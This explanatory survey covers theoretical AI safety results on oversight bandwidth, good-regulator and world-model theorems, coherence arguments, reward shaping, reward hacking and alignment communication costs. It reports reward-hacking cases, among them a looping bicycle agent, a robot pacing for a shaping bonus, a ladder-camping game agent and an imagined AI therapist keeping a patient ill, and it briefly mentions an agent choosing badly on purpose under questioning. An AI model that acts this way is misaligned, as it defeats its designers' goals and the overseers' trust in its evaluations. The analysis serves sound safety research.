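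An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal may do harm without any growing error in the theorem's sense, in which case the minimum data rate is zero. The theorem assumes that errors multiply by known factors, and nobody has shown that an AI system's conduct works this way in general. The linear formula also doesn't carry over directly to nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in these systems, keeping the state near a point, keeping it within a region and stabilizing it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. However, *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a controller can use a finite number of bits to stabilize a system whose growth factor is random and has no upper limit.

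### Where errors do multiply

The comparison with unstable machines is most convincing when an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a feedback loop in which the model chooses actions and reads the results. On a long task, intermediate results and error messages can crowd out the original instructions, and the agent drifts from its goal. They suggest repeating the instructions regularly, which works like a correction.

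The theorem may fit groups of agents even better. Telukunta and colleagues sketch a case that combines known kinds of failure. One agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this where other agents will read it. Those agents lock accounts and isolate devices, and the human staff receive thousands of plausible alerts that all come from one error.

If each failure causes an average of 1.5 new ones in the next round, one failure leads to about 58 in the tenth round and 3,300 in the twentieth. An overseer who responds only after 20 rounds may be too late, however good their information is. Reliability matters too, as in Sahai and Mitter's example. If an overseer clears every failure when paying attention but misses half of all rounds at random, the average number of failures stays bounded. The average square still grows without limit, because failures multiply during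 rare long lapses that an average audit rate doesn't reveal.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes in its account of requisite variety how often an overseer can intervene, how much power they have and whether they use it. These are easier to measure than the entropy of an agent's behavior. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well overseers detect problems, how good their interventions are, how long they take and whether the system recovers. The results will differ with the overseer's position, since a person who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in its details.

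Sahai and Mitter note that in control problems the machine's behavior is given. Unlike many control engineers, designers of agents can also change an agent or the connections between agents. If they cut the factor by which errors grow from 3 to 1.5 per step, the minimum information the controller needs falls from 1.585 bits per step to 0.585. If they cut the factor below 1, for example by limiting what agents can write to shared memory, errors die out by themselves and the minimum is zero.

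## What a competent agent must have inside it

A controller that receives enough information must still turn it into the right response. Ashby, whose law of requisite variety limits what a regulator with few responses can do, also argued that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Researchers have since proved stronger theorems about what an agent must know, given how well it performs. According to a related argument about preferences, an agent that nobody can exploit must maximize expected utility.

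### The good regulator theorem

Suppose the weather puts a room at 18, 20 or 22 degrees. A regulator sees the temperature and can raise it by 2 degrees, lower it by 2 or leave it alone. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the outcome's entropy. If the regulator always brings the room to 20 degrees, that entropy is zero.

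Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator makes one fixed response to each state of the system, where optimal means keeping the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If it responded to the same state in different ways and these led to different outcomes, always using the right response would lower the entropy. If they led to the same outcome, the variation would be needless complexity. The regulator's response is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

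The paper's title claims much more than this. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the function could be trivial. If the regulator had a button that set the room to 20 degrees in any weather, pressing it every time would be optimal and as simple as possible, and the response would carry no information about the weather. The theorem also doesn't require a good outcome, so a regulator that always produced 35 degrees would be just as successful.

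The original theorem assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to repair the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). One of Wentworth's versions gives the regulator only an imperfect observation of the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

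In Wentworth's strongest version, the regulator must also store what it has learned before it knows its task. Suppose a program reads today's weather data, keeps a short summary, and tomorrow must accept or refuse a bet on rain. If the bet is sure to be at even odds, the program needs to store only whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, it has to store the probability. If its summary is the same for a 30 percent chance of rain as for a 40 percent chance, it will get one of the two cases wrong when the bet is worth taking only above 35 percent. When the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the smallest adequate summary contains the probability of every state of the system, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

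*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensory input changes. For instance, an observer might say that a thermostat with its heater on believes the room is cold. The theorem applies widely, but the beliefs are the observer's interpretation and need not correspond to any separate part of the agent, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) makes clear.

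### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a result that does require a particular mechanism inside the controller. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle in 1976. The simplest case is a room with a constant draft. Let x be the number of degrees above the target temperature, u the heating and d the effect of the draft, and suppose that

next x = 0.5x + u + d.

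With d = −3 and no heating, the room settles 6 degrees below its target. A controller that heats in proportion to the current error, with u = −kx, brings the room closer to the target but never all the way, because it would supply no heat at zero error. The error settles at d/(0.5 + k). The temperature settles only if k is below 1.5, so the room always settles more than 1.5 degrees below its target.

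Now suppose the controller stores a number z, adds a quarter of the error x to it at every step, and sets u = −z. The stored number stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at its target. There, z is −3 and the heater supplies 3. When the error is zero, z follows the rule "next z = z", the same rule as a constant draft. This copy of the disturbance's behavior is the internal model. If the draft instead strengthens by 0.1 at every step, the controller leaves the room 0.4 degrees too cold forever, and it needs a second stored number to track the growth.

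Francis and Wonham's principle covers linear systems whose controllers must bring the error to zero even if the machine's properties change slightly. Without the requirement to handle such changes, a heater fixed at 3 would be enough to offset this draft. But if the heater delivered only 90 percent of its rated heat, the room would settle 0.6 degrees below target.

An internal model is necessary here but not sufficient for good control. If the controller added more than half the error to z at each step, the temperature would swing more and more widely.

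### Agents that cope with change

A causal model records which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them. Richens and Everitt, at Google DeepMind, study an agent that makes one decision to maximize a known utility. After someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, the agent knows what changed and must decide well without further training.

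They prove that if an agent decides optimally after every local change of this kind, and after every random mixture of such changes, an observer can use its policy to work out a causal model covering every variable that influences the utility. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of this type, except those with finely tuned probabilities and utilities.

The proof uses the points where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a technician must decide whether to call a specialist for a pump that may be leaking. Calling is worth 2 if the pump leaks and −1 if it doesn't. An experimenter sets the pressure to high and then, with probability 1 − q, also makes the pump leak. The technician knows q but can't see the pump.

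If high pressure alone leads to a leak 20 percent of the time, calling in that case is worth 0.2 · 2 − 0.8 · 1 = −0.4 on average. The technician should call when

q · (−0.4) + (1 − q) · 2 > 0,

which means when q is below about 0.83. An observer who sees the choice change at 0.83 can work backward to the 20 percent. If the choice changes at 0.74 when the pressure is low, the chance of a leak there is 10 percent, so pressure affects leaks. Records showing that high pressure and leaks occur together couldn't establish this, because they don't reveal which one causes the other.

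The result also holds for imperfect agents. When an agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The procedure may miss weak causal links, but it doesn't add false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is sufficient to find low-regret decisions after such changes. In this setting, a causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for an agent to adapt well, provided it uses the model well.

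A simplified version of the procedure was tested on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. The simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse of two decisions was within a permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30 percent of the difference in utility between the two decisions, the procedure identified the direction of causation about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

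The theorem limits what training can achieve. If the training data fit pressure causing leaks and leaks causing pressure equally well, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every change to either variable. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose decisions affect their utility by changing the environment, as most robots' decisions do, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them. It also applies only to agents that cope with changes to every relevant variable, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the model.

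### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that can pursue many long goals must represent the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent could act intelligently without doing so, because the world is its own best model. The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and never randomizes.

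A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice among several such sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short, so that on every goal up to depth n it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean estimates of the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that an observer can recover each p from the agent's policy with an error of at most

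√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5, this comes to:

| Goal depth n | Largest error at δ = 10% | Largest error at δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points | no useful bound |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |

The observer extracts a probability by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose pressing a button in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3. Both goals require the agent to press the button 100 times, but one is met if the door opens at most k times and the other if it opens more than k times. Each goal also requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

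The second goal is easier when k is small, but as k rises, an optimal agent switches to the first goal at k = 30, where the chance of at most k openings first exceeds one half. The observer subtracts 0.5 from 30 and divides by 100, which gives an estimate of 0.295. An agent with a failure rate of 20 percent might switch anywhere from k = 29 to k = 31, so the estimate would lie between 0.285 and 0.305. The goals have a depth of 201, because each of the 100 presses takes two subgoals and the first action takes one.

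The recovered model can leave out rare events entirely. If p is 1 in 1,000, n is 1,000 and δ is 10 percent, the error can be as large as 1.5 in 1,000, which is larger than p. A designer therefore can't assume that a capable agent's world model includes rare accidents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

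Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
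| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. However, these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there but doesn't test whether agents trained without one acquire it anyway. The recovered models' errors hardly fall beyond a depth of 100, probably because the agents' own models contain errors that longer goals can't remove.

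### Short-sighted and random agents

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the outcome, but not how likely. If it presses button A instead of button B, the chances of success might be 51 percent for A and 50 percent for B, or 99 percent and 1 percent. If both buttons have the same effect, either choice is optimal and reveals nothing about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing even an optimal policy for such goals doesn't narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability. A short-sighted agent may still have a world model, but its performance isn't evidence of one.

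The original theorem also assumes that the agent does not randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two door goals pursues the easier one half the time, so it always achieves at least half the best possible probability of success without knowing anything about the door. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so this stricter condition is the one relevant to them. For p = 0.5, a failure rate of 10 percent and a depth of 1,001, the error bound rises from 2.4 to about 3.2 points.

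Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask an agent that doesn't randomize to choose between r openings in a row and s failures in a row, then repeat the question with different values of r and s. Each choice reveals whether p^r or (1 − p)^s is larger.

The theorem holds even for agents that can't see which state they are in. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them by wandering at random, but it still has to know the probabilities when it picks its first action. The theorem holds here because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the probabilities.

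### What a world model reveals about an agent

Interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal activity to find out what it represents. Richens and Everitt cite a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match. The 2025 theorem gives researchers reason to expect more than a representation of the current state. It shows that a sufficiently capable and general agent must also encode, somewhere in the activity that produces its choices, how the environment changes.

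The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, so outsiders could in principle apply it to a model whose internals are private. But it requires a list of the environment's states and an agent that accepts very artificial goals. The small environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, an efficient search takes about 7 questions to find one switching point among 100, or about 14,000 in all. For an agent with 100 on-off sensors, the number of states alone makes this impossible. The procedure would also produce a wrong model if the agent deliberately chose badly under questioning, because the proof assumes competent choices.

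The theorem also doesn't show that the agent stores the model separately or plans with it. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, and add that an agent may know more about its environment than the procedure recovers. For example, it may have an accurate world model but plan too badly to act competently.

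An accurate model is no evidence of good aims either, because it helps an agent pursue any goal, whether or not its designers would approve. An observer has to know the goal before inferring the model. Suppose the technician at the pump loses 0.8 from a needless call, not 1. The choice then changes at a q of about 0.89, and an observer who still assumes a loss of 1 infers a 25 percent chance of a leak when the true figure is 20 percent.

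### The argument for maximizing expected utility

Older theorems infer an agent's goals from its preferences. The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, which takes the probabilities as given and infers a utility function. They proved that an agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness requires the agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them.
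- Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.
- Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to keep that preference when each is one prize in an otherwise identical gamble.
- Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Some writers on AI safety use this theorem to predict how advanced agents will behave. They add two premises to it. The first is that an agent that violates an axiom is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another available strategy. The second is that advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies, because training, competition or their own reflection will remove the tendency. The writers conclude that advanced agents will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

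The first added premise is easiest to defend for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It then has A again, but three dollars less.

Violating independence can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. It holds the toss between A and C and pays a dollar to replace A with B. If the coin then lands on B, it pays another dollar to swap B for A. It ends up with A or C, as it would have with the original toss, but it has paid two dollars if it gets A and one dollar if it gets C.

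In both examples, someone has to offer the right trades, and an agent that foresees the whole series can refuse the first one. Philosophers have devised longer schemes that work against some agents with foresight, but the argument still depends on which trades the agent will encounter.

### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley's main objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none if the Paris salary falls by $1,000, though it prefers the better-paid Paris job to the worse-paid one. The agent can't be indifferent between Paris and Rome in the usual sense, because the pay cut would then make it prefer Rome. No utility function fits these preferences, since Rome would need the same utility as both Paris jobs, which have different utilities.

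Thornley argues that such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome, then swap Rome for the worse-paid Paris job. With the rule, it refuses the second swap, so it avoids the dominated strategy and still has incomplete preferences. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies.

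Some critics reject this usage and call any proof a coherence theorem if it shows that an agent must have some kind of consistency to avoid some kind of self-defeating choice. There are many such proofs. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and argues that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness.

Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose the committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would leave the first member 1 unit worse off and the second 10 units better off, and the other would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer that hurts it, neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains 4.5 units on average. A committee that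 plans ahead therefore has a reason to set a rate at which it trades one member's interests against the other's, which makes its preferences more complete.

This reply is strong when an agent can foresee its choices and commit to a plan. If it can also choose at random between plans, any plan that no other plan beats for both members maximizes some weighted sum of their interests. But the weights can depend on which options are available. In the job example, an agent offered only Rome and the worse-paid Paris job may take either without following a dominated strategy, because the better-paid Paris job was never available. An agent that valued Rome and the better-paid Paris job equally would always take Rome over the worse-paid one.

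### What maximizing expected utility rules out

Rohin Shah made a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Even if an agent must maximize expected utility, this rules out no behavior unless the utility function is restricted. For example, a robot that only twitches is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to all others. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that an agent will acquire resources or resist interference.

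In a 2021 reply, Katja Grace argued that coherence arguments still describe a force toward goal-directed behavior. An agent that cares about outcomes and notices that its choices work against each other has a reason to correct them. This is a claim about how agents will change, and it applies only to those that care about outcomes and can revise themselves.

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, argues that coherence has real content in a simple enough setting. One example is when utility depends only on where an agent ends up. Suppose a delivery robot can reach either of two depots from each of two junctions at no cost. From one junction it pays a dollar to end at the north depot, and from the other it pays a dollar to end at the south depot. No utility function over final locations and money makes both choices optimal, but a function over whole histories could.

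The theorems therefore support predictions only when designers have independent reasons to think that an agent's preferences are complete and concern a limited set of outcomes. Richens and colleagues note that most current AI systems don't satisfy the strong rationality axioms these theorems assume. Designers may also want to avoid complete preferences, since some proposals for agents that accept being switched off depend on incomplete ones.

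## What a reward function must satisfy to be safe to optimize

Coherence theorems let us infer what an agent values from its choices. Designers who train an agent work in the opposite direction, choosing a reward and hoping that an agent that maximizes it will do what they want. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is one that ranks policies exactly as the designers would. Some changes to a reward are provably harmless, but for most proxies, some change in policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

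### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. This can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a reward for driving toward its goal and no penalty for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

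An example with two states is enough to reproduce the problem. A robot can be at a door or at a workbench, and it earns 1 for each step it stays at the bench and nothing for walking. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that starts at the bench and stays there has a return of 10. If the designers add a bonus of 2.7 for each walk from the door to the bench, walking back and forth from the bench has a return of 0.9 · 2.7/(1 − 0.81), or about 12.8. The best policy is then to keep walking back and forth instead of staying at the bench to work.

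Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. The optimal policies are then the same as without the bonus. If the bench has a potential of 3 and the door 0, walking to the bench still earns a bonus of 2.7, but walking away costs 3 and staying costs 0.3 per step. Staying now has a return of 7 and pacing has −3, compared with 10 and 0 before the designers added any bonus.

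Both returns fell by 3, the potential of the state where the robot started. This happens in general because, in the sum of the discounted bonuses along a path, the potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once. Only the starting state's potential remains, which the agent cannot change. As Klassen points out, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

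A badly chosen potential can still slow learning. The ideal potential for a state is its value, the return an optimal agent would get from there. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, notes that with that potential, a standard planning method finishes in a single pass. Designers don't know these values in advance, but a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal, can help.

### When the formula is necessary

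The potential formula is sufficient in any environment. Ng and colleagues also prove that it is necessary "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. In Parr's explanation, for any bonus of another form, there is some environment in which that bonus changes the optimal policy. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar sufficient condition in 1975, and Ng and colleagues with the partial converse.)

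Designers therefore need the formula if they want a guarantee without knowing how the environment works, but not for a particular environment. For example, a plain bonus for walking to the bench does no harm if it is below about 2.11, although no choice of potentials produces such a bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

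Sources disagree about how much the theorem changed practice. Parr tells students that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, finds that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on plain bonuses that lack the guarantee. Parr also says that people sometimes leave the discount factor out of the shaping reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gains 3 on one step and loses 3 on the next then has a discounted net gain of 0.3 each time, which may change its behavior.

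The guarantee can also fail when training episodes end. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the sum of the bonuses then includes the discounted potential of the final state, which depends on the agent's actions. Suppose an agent can end an episode in either of two states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, the totals with the bonus are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the state that gives no reward. It makes this mistake at any discount factor above about 0.10.

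The remedy is to treat the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. An earlier proposal removed the bonus from the last move instead. Grześ explains that this merely shifts the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can have misleading potentials too.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

Shaping starts from a true reward that the designers already have, but usually they have only an approximation, or proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still treat two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward.

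Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room.

- A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but it never prefers a set of rooms that is truly worse.
- A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

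A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can be safe or unsafe, depending on how large those differences are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. It ranks a robot that cleans the attic half the time above one that always cleans the kitchen, although the first robot's true reward is 0.5 and the second's is 1.

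Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Any useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often, with discounting, the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two such directions differ, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies can vary continuously, so two policies that differ by such a change always exist.

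### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under two natural restrictions that exclude policies training is unlikely to produce. The first keeps only policies whose proxy return is within some small distance of the best, and the second keeps only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. The theorem still applies because both sets allow small continuous changes in every direction.

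If the set of policies is finite, such as all those that never randomize, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward toward one that reverses some ranking. Just before two policies swap places, they tie, and the reward at that point is unhackable because a tie doesn't count as hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on a single line.

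The result guarantees only that such a proxy exists. To find one, designers would need to know a good deal about the true ranking, and they lack that knowledge. There may also be little room to simplify. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. A proxy can treat two of them as equal, but treating any three as equal makes it constant.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Even if the reward is correct, errors in the model can make a worse policy look better. The same kind of impossibility holds for large sets of policies, and restricting the agent to a finite set doesn't guarantee avoiding it. If small errors in ranking policies are acceptable, however, the paper shows that an agent can stay within that tolerance by not planning too far ahead.

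### Why a hackable reward may do no harm

Unhackability is a very strong sufficient condition for avoiding reward hacking. The theorem shows that designers usually can't satisfy it, but not that hacking will result. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives a reward of 0.99 for cleaning the kitchen instead of 1. This proxy is hackable because it ranks a policy that cleans the attic 99.5 percent of the time above one that always cleans the kitchen. But choosing the wrong policy of the two loses only half a percent of one room's value, and a robot that maximizes the proxy will clean all three rooms, as its designers want.

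The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues mention a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. The proxy would rank that below washing dishes, so the proxy is hackable, but nobody expects the robot to discover such a policy during training. It is more worrying when the true reward rises at first, which leads designers to trust the proxy, and then collapses as training continues.

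Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five, which suggests that hacking is common but not universal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability standard "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a good definition should exclude proxies that were never reasonable and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

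Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". That goes further than their theorem, which rules out one kind of guarantee. Their practical advice is easier to defend. They recommend that designers either use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and test it before deployment, or limit how strongly they optimize the reward.

### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

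Some small errors in a reward do much more damage than the cleaning robot's. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the error is to reward a step toward a goal as though it were valuable in itself. The example has three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- In the means state the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
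- In the end state the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy keeps moving. On average it spends 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so its average reward per step is

(M − 1)/(1/ε + 2).

With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, a cycle takes 52 steps and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, which averages −1 per step.

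Suppose the designers put a reward of 1, a twentieth of M, on the means and leave the rest of the reward function correct. Moving on earns 21 every 52 steps, about 0.40 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays, which is the worst thing it could do by the true reward.

The agent stays whenever the reward on the means exceeds M/(1/ε + 1). For M = 20 the limits are:

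| Chance of leaving the common state | Limit on the reward for the means | Limit as a share of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.39 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

Keeping the reward below the limit is both necessary and sufficient in this example, apart from ties. The limit is low when the agent can rarely return to the end, because a small reward on every step then outweighs an occasional large one.

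Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for the same three states, using proxies that mix the true reward with each state's value, meaning how promising the state is. However small the share of value in the mix, maximizing the proxy leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a share of 10 percent, the proof covers M above 900 and ε below 1/30. These conditions are far from necessary, since a direct calculation shows that an M of about 17 is enough at ε = 1/30.

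Training on human preferences can produce such a proxy. People comparing two short clips of behavior may favor the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method assumes they judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps by this preference, then given enough data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the learned reward is about 18.3 for the means and about 19.6 for the end, relative to the common state. Under this reward, staying at the means looks about 25 times as good as moving on.

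The same numbers would do no harm if they were used as potentials. The agent would gain 18.3 for reaching the means but nothing for remaining there, and it would lose that amount over the rest of the cycle. So a designer can safely reward progress by rewarding changes in value, but not by rewarding value itself on every step.

Similarly, an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely, collecting reward from a learned reward model. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder practicing one-minute abstentions, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

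Their result about learned rewards holds in any environment with finitely many states, but their proof that such a proxy leads to the worst policy covers only the three-state example. They expect the same problem in other environments if the agent can rarely return to highly rewarding states but can easily stay in promising ones that bring little true reward. They acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems.

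### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Even a good way of learning rewards requires people to communicate what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) derives lower bounds on how much communication this takes. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. The agents agree when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value differ by at most ε, with high probability.

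Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method needs a number of bits of at least the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε).

This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Taking the logarithm to base 2 and ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 gives:

| Objectives M | Agents N | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3,300 |
| 500 | 10 | 330,000 |
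| 5 | 1 million | 33 trillion |
| 2^100 | 10 | 8 × 10^32 |

Ten agents with five objectives need about as many bits as 400 characters of plain text. Even 500 objectives require fewer bits than a digital photograph. The bound is prohibitive only when there are astronomically many objectives or a very large number of agents. It includes a factor of N² because every pair of agents must agree. If a million AI agents only had to agree with one overseer, five objectives would take about 33 million bits.

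Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This follows if the number of separate values is exponentially large, for example if each possible state of the world needs its own objective. The theorem doesn't show that humans have that many separate values.

A low bound doesn't mean that agreement is easy, either. Nayebi's own procedure guarantees agreement after a number of messages of the order of

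M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states in a task and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With five objectives, ten agents and both tolerances at 0.01, the second term alone is about 10^17. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched for some kinds of method, but only "up to polynomial terms", and here those terms make up nearly the whole cost. The number of messages that agents really need could lie anywhere in between.

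Agreement also doesn't guarantee good behavior, because an AI agent could estimate an objective exactly as people do and then ignore it. Conversely, an agent may need to know only which action is best, not how good each one is. Nayebi notes that the framework can cover this case by making the best action the thing to agree on.

### Whether pretraining pays the cost

Some critics of the bound have suggested that language models easily acquire most of the information it requires during pretraining, when they learn to predict text. If people's values are complicated but the text largely reveals them, developers may need to give the model only a short pointer to what it has already learned.

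Defenders reply that a pointer is short only because the model has already narrowed down the possibilities, and that the bound applies whenever this happens. Critics agree but say that some bits are much easier to get than others. Thirty trillion tokens at 16 bits each come to about 5 × 10^14 bits, far more than the requirement in most rows of the table, and developers don't have to ask anyone for them.

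The critics make the stronger argument about practical difficulty, because the lower bound counts bits without measuring how hard each one is to obtain. But a large training set may still lack the right information, and a short instruction may not pick out the values people intended.

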